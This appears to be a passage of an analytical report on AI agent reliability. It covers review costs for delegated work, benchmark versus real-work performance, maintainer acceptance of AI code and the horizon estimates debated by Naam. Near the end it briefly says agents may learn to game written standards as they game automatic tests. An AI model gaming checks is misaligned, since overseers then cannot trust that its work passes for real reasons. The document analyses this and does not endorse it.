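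BABA-Bench gives the clearest sign that the difficulty has moved from carrying out a plan to finding one. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan and showed that carrying it out was a problem in itself. On BABA-Bench's cases, newer models mostly fail because they don't find the plan. Without help, Gemini 3.7 Flash fully passed 30% of the cases and Muse Spark 1.2 passed 44%. When the testers supplied a verified route through each case, the rates rose to 91% and 97%.

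## How reliable an AI system must be before work is left to it

An agent that can do a task once may not do it every time, which matters to an employer who wants to leave work to it. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a customer-service test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt but succeeded on all of eight attempts only 25% of the time.

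If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the model would succeed eight times in a row only 2% of the time. Its success must therefore have depended heavily on the particular request, as in METR's tests.

### Software work and document work

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 396 tasks. The tasks covered software, web research and document processing, and ranged from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Each model tried each task three times with each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs in all. A partial-credit score gave the agents points for the parts they got right:

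| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores on software tasks halved as the tasks got longer, while scores on document tasks hardly changed. This is probably because the time a person takes was a poor measure of how much the agent had to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

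Weak models account for much of the fall in success on longer software tasks. On tasks of more than half an hour, Kimi K2.5 fully completed 82% of the software work and 84% of the document work, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 0.5% and 7%. The study left out the leading proprietary models, which would probably have done better. It defines reliability as succeeding on every attempt, but its main results by length are averages over single attempts and partial credit. These results show that success falls with length, but are weaker evidence about consistency across attempts.

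Its two other measures need more caution. One compares how much results vary on long and short tasks, and the strongest models had the largest increase. Khanal and colleagues call this a sign of capability, but most of the increase comes from lower pass rates on the longer tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, and it is largest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5 passed 94% of the shorter tasks and 83% of the longer ones. That drop alone would make the variance 2.4 times as large, and the measured figure was 2.6.

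The last measure is meant to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently. In effect, it flags a run when five consecutive tool calls use at least four different tools. A well-organised agent might do that, while one that kept repeating a failed command would not be flagged. On the longest tasks, the measure flagged two of the best models most often (19% and 13% of runs), but this may only mean that they used their tools in more varied ways.

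Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks, at 75% and 76%, but 55% and 34% on the longest. This may be the most useful result for someone choosing a model.

### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that it hasn't. The Princeton group, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, borrowed its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 12 measures to test whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids serious harm when it fails.

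The group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service cases. It ran every task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in general research.

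The newest models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy much more closely. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The models were only slightly more consistent, and only slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. On the research tasks, some of the latest models were worse at this than earlier ones. An employer who reviewed only the work an agent was unsure of would therefore miss many errors.

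The result on consistency is less worrying than it sounds. Each task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs scores a perfect 1, the same as one that passes all five, while an agent that passes four scores 0.36. An agent can therefore become less consistent by this measure as it goes from never succeeding to usually succeeding. The measure is a reasonable way to separate consistency from capability, but an employer would prefer the agent that passes four runs to the one that fails all five.

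Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept it only for models close to perfect, and expect researchers to keep writing harder tests that models fail. But closing a company's books each month doesn't get harder as models improve. Once an agent succeeds in 99% of runs on a fixed set of tasks, its consistency score can't be below 0.96. Greater capability can therefore make models reliable at a particular job long before they are reliable on the latest benchmark.

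### When delegation pays

How reliable an agent must be depends on what happens when it fails. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, describes an arrangement in which an agent tries a task, an expert reviews the result, and the expert does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The average task was worth about $398 of an expert's time, and reviewing the agent's attempt cost $86.

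GPT-5 produced better work than the human expert 39% of the time. Its running cost was 474 times lower than the expert's pay, but once review and rework were included, using it was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do everything. With the same costs included, using GPT-4o, which produced better work than the expert 12.5% of the time, cost more than using no AI.

That calculation leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses. Let h be the cost of having a person do the task, a the agent's cost, r the cost of review and q the agent's success rate. If reviewers miss a share u of the failures, and each missed failure causes a loss L, delegation pays when

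a + r + (1 − q)[(1 − u)h + uL] < h

The employer always pays for the agent and the review. When the agent fails, the employer either pays a person to redo the task or suffers the loss.

Suppose a bookkeeping task costs $400 when a person does it and $20 when an agent does it, plus $60 to review the agent's work. If the reviewer catches every failure and a person redoes those tasks, delegation saves money when the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time. If a tenth of failures go unnoticed and each costs $10,000, the average cost of a failure rises from $400 to $1,360, and the agent must succeed about 76% of the time. If reviewers get careless and miss 30% of failures, the agent must succeed about 90% of the time.

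The loss from an AI system's mistake can be hard to pass on to anyone else. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about a refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

An agent can also cost more to run when it fails. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run on a software task used more than twice as much input text as the median successful one. The extra cost hardly matters at $20 a task, but it would if running the agent cost nearly as much as paying a person.

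### When review can stop

Without review, r is zero and every failure goes unnoticed. In the bookkeeping example, the average cost of a task is then $20 plus $10,000 times the failure rate, so the agent is cheaper than a person if it succeeds more than 96.2% of the time.

But the employer could also keep the reviewer. Dropping the review saves $60 per task but raises the average cost of a failure from $1,360 to $10,000, so it saves money overall only if the agent succeeds more than 99.3% of the time. Between 76% and 99.3%, the cheapest arrangement is an agent with a human reviewer. The agent's failure rate must fall about 34-fold, from 24% to 0.7%, to get from the bottom of that range to the top.

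These figures depend heavily on the size of the loss. The table keeps the other costs the same and assumes that reviewers miss a tenth of failures.

| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Delegation with review beats a person above | Dropping the review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 22% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 76% | 99.3% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.7% | 99.993% |

So the objection's third premise, that employers need far better than even odds, is right about costly work that nobody checks but usually wrong about work delegated with a competent reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability because humans review their output.

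*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gets a similar result by counting minutes. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600. Checking is then worthwhile until fewer than about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. Until a model's unchecked drafts are that accurate, a sensible reviewer responds to a better model by checking less, so the work gets faster but no more accurate.

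Employers also have to find out how reliable the agent is. Lijo calculates that an employer would need to audit about 350 drafts in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Confirming the 99.3% reliability in the bookkeeping example with the same confidence would take about 430, or 36 years of monthly closes for one client. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients could collect that many in a month or two, though it might have to start again whenever it changed models.

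The temptation to stop reviewing earlier is strong, because even a perfect agent would cost $80 a task with review and $20 without. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speed-up from GPT-5 on GDPval to 3.6 times, even if every result were right. Lijo also tested what happens when reviewers trust an agent too much, using AI reviewers and briefs with nine figures each. Reviewers told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it really did checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but if they also check less as agents improve, u will rise as q does.

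### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks high reliability takes much longer to reach than people might expect from impressive demonstrations. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the process a "march of nines". Getting something to work 90% of the time is the first nine, and each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes the same amount of work again. Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there. He expects serious software work to be similar, because one mistake can expose millions of people's data, but he also said that failure does less harm in many other jobs.

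Karpathy's rule that every nine of reliability takes the same effort implies that failure rates fall exponentially as work continues. Forecasts based on steadily doubling time horizons imply the same thing. By Ord's conversion, a nine takes about a year at the recent pace of horizon growth, whereas two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly the nines will come and how many a job needs.

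In the bookkeeping example, dropping the review of delegated work requires about one and a half more nines of reliability. That would take two and a half to four years at Tesla's pace, or a year and a half at the recent pace of horizon growth. The faster estimate holds only if reliability in bookkeeping improves as quickly as METR's software results, which nobody has shown.

Karpathy has since become more positive about agents. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The Decoder called the change a dramatic reversal. The change is evidence against his earlier view of how soon agents would be useful, but weaker evidence against the march of nines, because an agent can basically work and still need someone to check what it does.

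### Self-driving cars in 2026

Karpathy's main example is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. In the interview he said Waymo still had very few cars and relied on people working out of sight. By September 2026 it offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates for individual cities add up to more than 3,500 cars (repeated in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In California alone, it was completing about 357,000 rides a week, based on the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

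Waymo reports that its cars, over about 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. Quartz (2026) notes, though, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026.

Karpathy was right that people work out of sight to support driverless cars. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped cars about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. A car can therefore be much safer than a human driver and still get stuck far more often. In the formula, q is well short of 100%, but u is tiny because somebody notices the failure when a car stops for help. An office agent that reliably stopped and asked when it was unsure could likewise work without routine review, even with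 a fairly modest success rate. However, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to recognise which of their answers are wrong was among the abilities that had improved least.

Waymo's history supports Karpathy's claim that a good demonstration can come more than a decade before a widely available product, but it may be a poor guide to how long AI will take to automate office work. Patel suggested that much of the delay in self-driving came from teaching cars to perceive the world and handle unfamiliar situations, which language models can already do to some extent. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that ability the models have without further work, but he accepted Patel's other point, that running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car.

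### People make mistakes too

The bookkeeping example has so far assumed that people do the work perfectly. Patel estimates that human drivers make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years, and Waymo's safety figures compare its cars with human drivers. Employers can reasonably compare AI systems with human workers too, rather than with perfection.

Suppose that the human bookkeeper makes an unnoticed $10,000 mistake in 2% of tasks. Having a person do the task then costs an average of $600, including the mistakes. The success rate above which delegation with review is cheaper than the person falls from 76% to 66%, and the rate for delegation without review falls from 96.2% to 94.2%. Human error is therefore a reason to delegate sooner, but the employer should still keep the review until the success rate reaches about 99.3%, because that threshold depends on comparing the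 agent's work with and without review. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) makes the related point that delegating without checks can lower the overall success rate if the AI is less reliable than the worker it replaces.

It can also be unclear what counts as a mistake. The experts who graded GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed the work GPT-5 had lost on to a person, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. The most common verdict was that its work was usable but weaker. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning using the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. The experts didn't rate human failures this way, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

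Even if an agent and a person have the same error rate, their errors may not be equally harmful. A bookkeeper who misunderstands prepaid insurance gets it wrong for their own clients. If a firm uses one model for all its clients, the same misunderstanding could affect every set of accounts in the same month. The firm might notice sooner, because the error would keep turning up, but it would have far more accounts to correct.

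## Work that has no clear test of success

A task is checkable if a program can quickly test whether it succeeded. A messy task has unclear goals, missing information, other people involved or no automatic test of success. Most jobs contain both kinds. When a bookkeeper closes the month's accounts, a program can confirm that debits equal credits, but not that the company has set aside a sensible amount for customers who won't pay. The bookkeeper learns whether the amount was sensible months later, and even then may not be able to tell a bad estimate from bad luck.

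The difference affects how models learn, because reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. For a checkable task, a computer can grade millions of attempts at very little cost. To grade estimates of unpaid bills, a developer would have to wait to see which customers paid, or hire accountants to judge each attempt. AI companies therefore have good reason to train models most heavily on checkable tasks. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

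The lack of a clear test also limits what an agent can do about its own mistakes. Retrying, rolling back and auditing all require a way to tell a good result from a bad one. An agent that writes five explanations of a jump in costs gains nothing from the extra attempts if it can't tell which is right.

Heavy training on checkable tasks also makes benchmark scores overstate models' abilities. METR pointed out in January 2026 that any task a program can grade can also be used for training. To avoid overrating models at all, an automatically graded benchmark would have to be more realistic than AI companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

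### METR's messiness score

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR tried to measure the effect of messiness. It listed 16 features that make real work messy and gave each of its longer tasks one point for every feature that applied. These include mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent works, the need to coordinate with others in real time, and instructions that don't explain how the work will be scored. The average was only 3.2 points, and no task had more than eight. The monthly close would probably score higher than most of these tasks, since payments are hard to reverse, invoices keep arriving and the bookkeeper isn't told how the work will be scored.

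Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner tasks, and METR saw no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

This is evidence that agents do worse on messy work than on tidy work but are improving equally fast at both. However, a program could grade even the messiest task in the suite, so the comparison left out work whose success is a matter of opinion. The score also counts every feature equally, although some surely matter more than others.

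### Code that passes the tests and still isn't good enough

Software is good for comparing automatic scoring with human judgement, because a program and a person can assess the same piece of work. In an open-source project, anyone can propose a change to the code, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project. A change can pass every automatic test and still be badly documented, hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of the code.

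In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 changes that the developers of two large software projects had already made. The changes had taken the developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's changes in full and judged that none could be merged without further work.

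Only four of the 15 changes passed the developers' tests. The agent didn't write adequate tests of its own for any of the four. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. That would still be a useful saving, but four changes are too few to establish a rate, and METR calls the repair times rough. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the harness was basic.

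METR (2026) followed this up with actual maintainers and more models. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They didn't know which changes came from AI.

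The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, all of which the projects had already accepted once before. They accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. METR divides the AI rate by the human rate to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, which gives about 55%. So maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass. Across all attempts, including those that failed the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes.

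METR got much the same result when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the maintainers' objections weren't just about finishing touches.

The comparison is unfair to the agents in one important way, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from the maintainers and revises the work. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the problems. The comparison was lenient in other ways. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the tasks were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

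The agents' lack of a chance to revise their work matters less for full automation than for delegation. An employer who reviews an agent's work can send it back with comments. If no person routinely checks the work, another AI system has to provide the comments, and it would need to share the maintainers' standards.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and such tests may fail a different solution that is equally correct. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one. By 2026, a bigger concern with SWE-bench Verified was that its problems had leaked into training data, which is why OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different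 benchmark.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' decision about whether to merge code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The developers also listed their requirements for merging a solution. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Solutions that pass every blocker get a weighted score for all the criteria.

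The current version, which Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts particular weight on unstated requirements. For instance, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. Other tests leave far less to infer. Cognition quotes a task from another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that specifies which features the agent can ignore and requires the new program to run at least 5,000 times as fast as the old one.

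Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a score of 49.1%. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero, and no solution can get more than full marks, so the share of solutions that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the model's score. Fable 5.2 therefore produces something a maintainer could plausibly merge about half the time or more.

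The stricter standard lowered weaker models' scores most. Between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while that of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Some of the difference may come from the larger tasks. Still, models with similar scores on one coding test can evidently have very different scores on another that demands more thoroughness.

Cognition published no score for human developers, so 49.1% can't be read as halfway to human performance. People might not get close to 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security hole in one case.

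### Deciding what is worth doing

Maintainers can write down much of what they want from a piece of code, but it is harder to write down what makes a research question worth asking, or how to decide which of a company's problems its owner should hear about first.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

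The November suite from Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that depend on this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

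Newer models do better, however. METR describes evaluations designed by models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the standard METR's researchers would want for their own work.

These two descriptions show progress but not how fast it is. Nobody knows how far "clearly below" was from the bar, or how much more a model has to improve before its designs are useful. The opinions also all come from staff at one organisation. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

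Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, from August 2026, measures research judgement. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model it tested, matched them 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

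The human researchers had trouble too, at first agreeing with one another only 53% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their ratings and Anthropic kept only the confident ones. This work is hard to automate partly because experts don't agree on what good work looks like.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025. It then compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026, rather than asking for opinions. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on concrete approaches. This tests whether models think like the researchers in a field, which isn't quite the same as having good ideas, because a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would score badly.

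### Where AI judgement already beats experts

The best evidence against a general weakness in judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model decides which experiment to run, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Because the coding agent is always the same, a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard.

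Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed about 43% of the computing to reach the same score. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be small. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores, however, have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

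Both can be true if extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Suppose doubling the computing power adds three points to a score. A model 2.3 times as efficient then gains only 3.6 points with the same amount of computing power. The efficiency figure matters most to a laboratory short of computing power, while the final score is more informative for an employer who wants the best possible result.

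TasteVal's result is compatible with the poor results on METR's judgement tasks, because the two test different things. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a way of scoring the answer, so a bad choice of experiment shows up as a worse score or wasted computing. Someone who designs a new evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and has no score to consult. Sherburn's definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, but TasteVal doesn't test that.

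Office work involves both kinds of judgement. When the accounts don't match the bank statement, a bookkeeper has to decide where to look first, and soon finds out whether the choice was good. TasteVal suggests that AI agents could become very good at such decisions. It gives much less reason to expect them to know which of ten unusual costs to raise with the owner.

### A barrier or a lag?

The objection holds only if messy work stays difficult for years. If agents are two years behind on messy work but improve at the same pace as on checkable work, then in late 2028 they will do messy work as well as they do checkable work today. If they improve only half as fast on messy work, the two-year lag grows by six months every year.

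METR's maintainer study has the most direct data on whether maintainers' acceptance is rising as fast as test scores, but the data don't settle the matter. The adjusted acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, maintainers' acceptance rose faster than test scores.

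The reasons for rejection show some progress that a count of accepted changes would miss. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected changes were working code with poor style. The main improvement from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Models seem to learn first to write code that works and then to write code that maintainers want.

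AI companies also have a plausible way to train models on messy work. METR suggested in 2025 that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if AI judges can give useful grades where no automatic test exists. FrontierCode shows how people could help by writing down their standards in enough detail for repeated grading. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in its first version took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's working time. A large AI company could easily afford that for many professions.

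However, agents may learn to game written standards, as they do automatic tests. An AI judge also needs some of the judgement it is supposed to teach. It can probably recognise undocumented code, but Fable 5's result on TASTE suggests that even a leading model would have been a poor judge of research proposals in August 2026.

AI is therefore unlikely to become capable of all messy work at the same time. Where experts broadly agree and can explain their standards, as with most of what maintainers want, the evidence suggests that AI's progress will lag behind its progress on checkable tasks. For choices whose results take months to appear, or on which experts disagree, there is too little evidence to forecast either way. METR (2026) makes a similar distinction in its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2, a text Anthropic had the chance to edit. METR considers the model a substantial step up on checkable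 tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Disagreement among experts also makes the human standard less demanding than it seems. If two experienced researchers choose the same proposal only slightly more often than chance, an employer has little basis for either faulting an AI system's choice or trusting it. The employer may have to give the system real decisions and wait for the results to learn whether it chooses well.

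## How AI agents do on real work assignments

AI companies have begun to publish records of how agents do on work assigned by the companies' own staff. The tasks are ones researchers needed done, so these records avoid a weakness of most benchmarks, whose tasks are chosen for being easy to grade. The fullest account so far is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026).

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

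In October, OpenAI's agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which also gives success rates by type of work between 1 August and 18 October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users.

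OpenAI's September report of the same name explains how it made similar earlier estimates. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the new figures can't simply be added to the September ones.

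Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are, because tasks with no clear ending are often messy. The larger problem, which OpenAI points out, is that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the delegated work to four tenths from one month to another, and the rest was serving code, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% at the rates above, without any improvement in the agents.

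The success rates could instead understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder tasks of the same length as the year went on. The September report found that they were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. I doubt that changes in delegation explain a doubling in seven months, but these data can't rule it out.

Completing tasks without help is a demanding standard. In the six months covered by the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so the success rate including those tasks was more than twice the rate without help. This is how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", which works under human direction and can do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

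Researchers evidently find such agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that each day, agents ran for an average total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Yet the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited them to people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

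An agent that fails at more than half of its half-day tasks can still be worth as much as a large part of a team. This is good evidence for delegating tasks to agents, but it is only weak evidence about whether the work could continue without the researchers.

### Naam's argument that the real horizon is minutes

On METR's benchmarks, AI agents now succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take people about a work week. Naam argues that the companies' internal data contradict the impression these results give. Naam thinks that because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, forecasts that extend the benchmark trend badly overestimate both what agents can do now and how fast they are improving.

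At an 80% success rate, Naam's benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, using models matched to those in the companies' data.

Naam also gives much larger ratios, based on the best model available on 1 September. That model had an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The matched ratios are fairer, because most of the difference between a matched ratio of 33 and a ratio of 133 comes from comparing one model's benchmark score with another model's work.

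Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google described in October. Two findings in Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), fit a short horizon. Google saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and people remained involved in the work, although AI was automating some components of it.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check of the arithmetic. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2 hours 50 minutes, and the midpoint of the next band is twice that. Fitting METR's formula to October's success rates of 46% and 35% at those points gives a slope of 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Faisal also reported 16 minutes as OpenAI's adjusted horizon, and Naam's ratio implies a similar figure of 12 minutes. So Naam's claim that the 80% horizon is a matter of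 minutes follows from OpenAI's data, if METR's curve is the right one to use.

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is sensitive to small changes in the results because it is extrapolated from tasks that take far longer. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be less than ten. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. It therefore seems safer to say that OpenAI's agents have even odds on a task of about two hours than that they are reliable for 16 minutes.

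### How fast the internal horizon is growing

Naam also claims that the gap widened between June and October. If so, the widening matters more than the gap's size, because a growing gap could delay full automation for much longer than a constant one, which would delay it by a fixed time.

The evidence from the March and October success rates is ambiguous. The table shows the horizons they imply when each month's curve has its own slope and when both curves use the average of the two slopes.

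| Curve | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Shared slope | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, as expected from Naam's argument, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. With a shared slope, both horizons doubled about every three and a half months, almost exactly the pace METR reported in November.

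The shared slope reproduces all four success rates to within about 1.5 percentage points, so we can't tell from these rates which version is right. Agents improved a little more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. With separate slopes, that difference flattens the curve and holds down the 80% horizon, even though agents got better at both. METR's benchmark data have the same pattern, and a shared slope predicted unseen results there better than separate slopes did.

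This check uses only four numbers, and Naam's comparison starts in June rather than March, so the check isn't a refutation. A direct measurement of how often agents finish 15-minute tasks would be better evidence than either curve. But the share of half-day tasks that agents finish unaided has nearly tripled, so I wouldn't conclude from the 80% horizon alone that progress on real work is slow.

### Replies to Naam

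One of the three criticisms Naam's article takes up is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert, because it covers mathematics as well as software, and models can be much better at one than the other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher on software, at 167. The overall score therefore makes Astra look somewhat better at a software researcher's work than it is.

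The gap doesn't depend on the ECI, however. On METR's November suite, Astra had a 50% horizon of about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's success rates. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's researchers used a mix of models and the human times for most of METR's longest tasks are estimates. But no plausible adjustment to an index would remove a difference that large.

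Another criticism is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask for a result the data can't support, or forget to mention a file the agent can't open. Benchmark builders can remove such tasks, but a company may still record them as failures. As in the earlier example of Opus 4.5, impossible tasks mainly shorten the horizons at high success rates.

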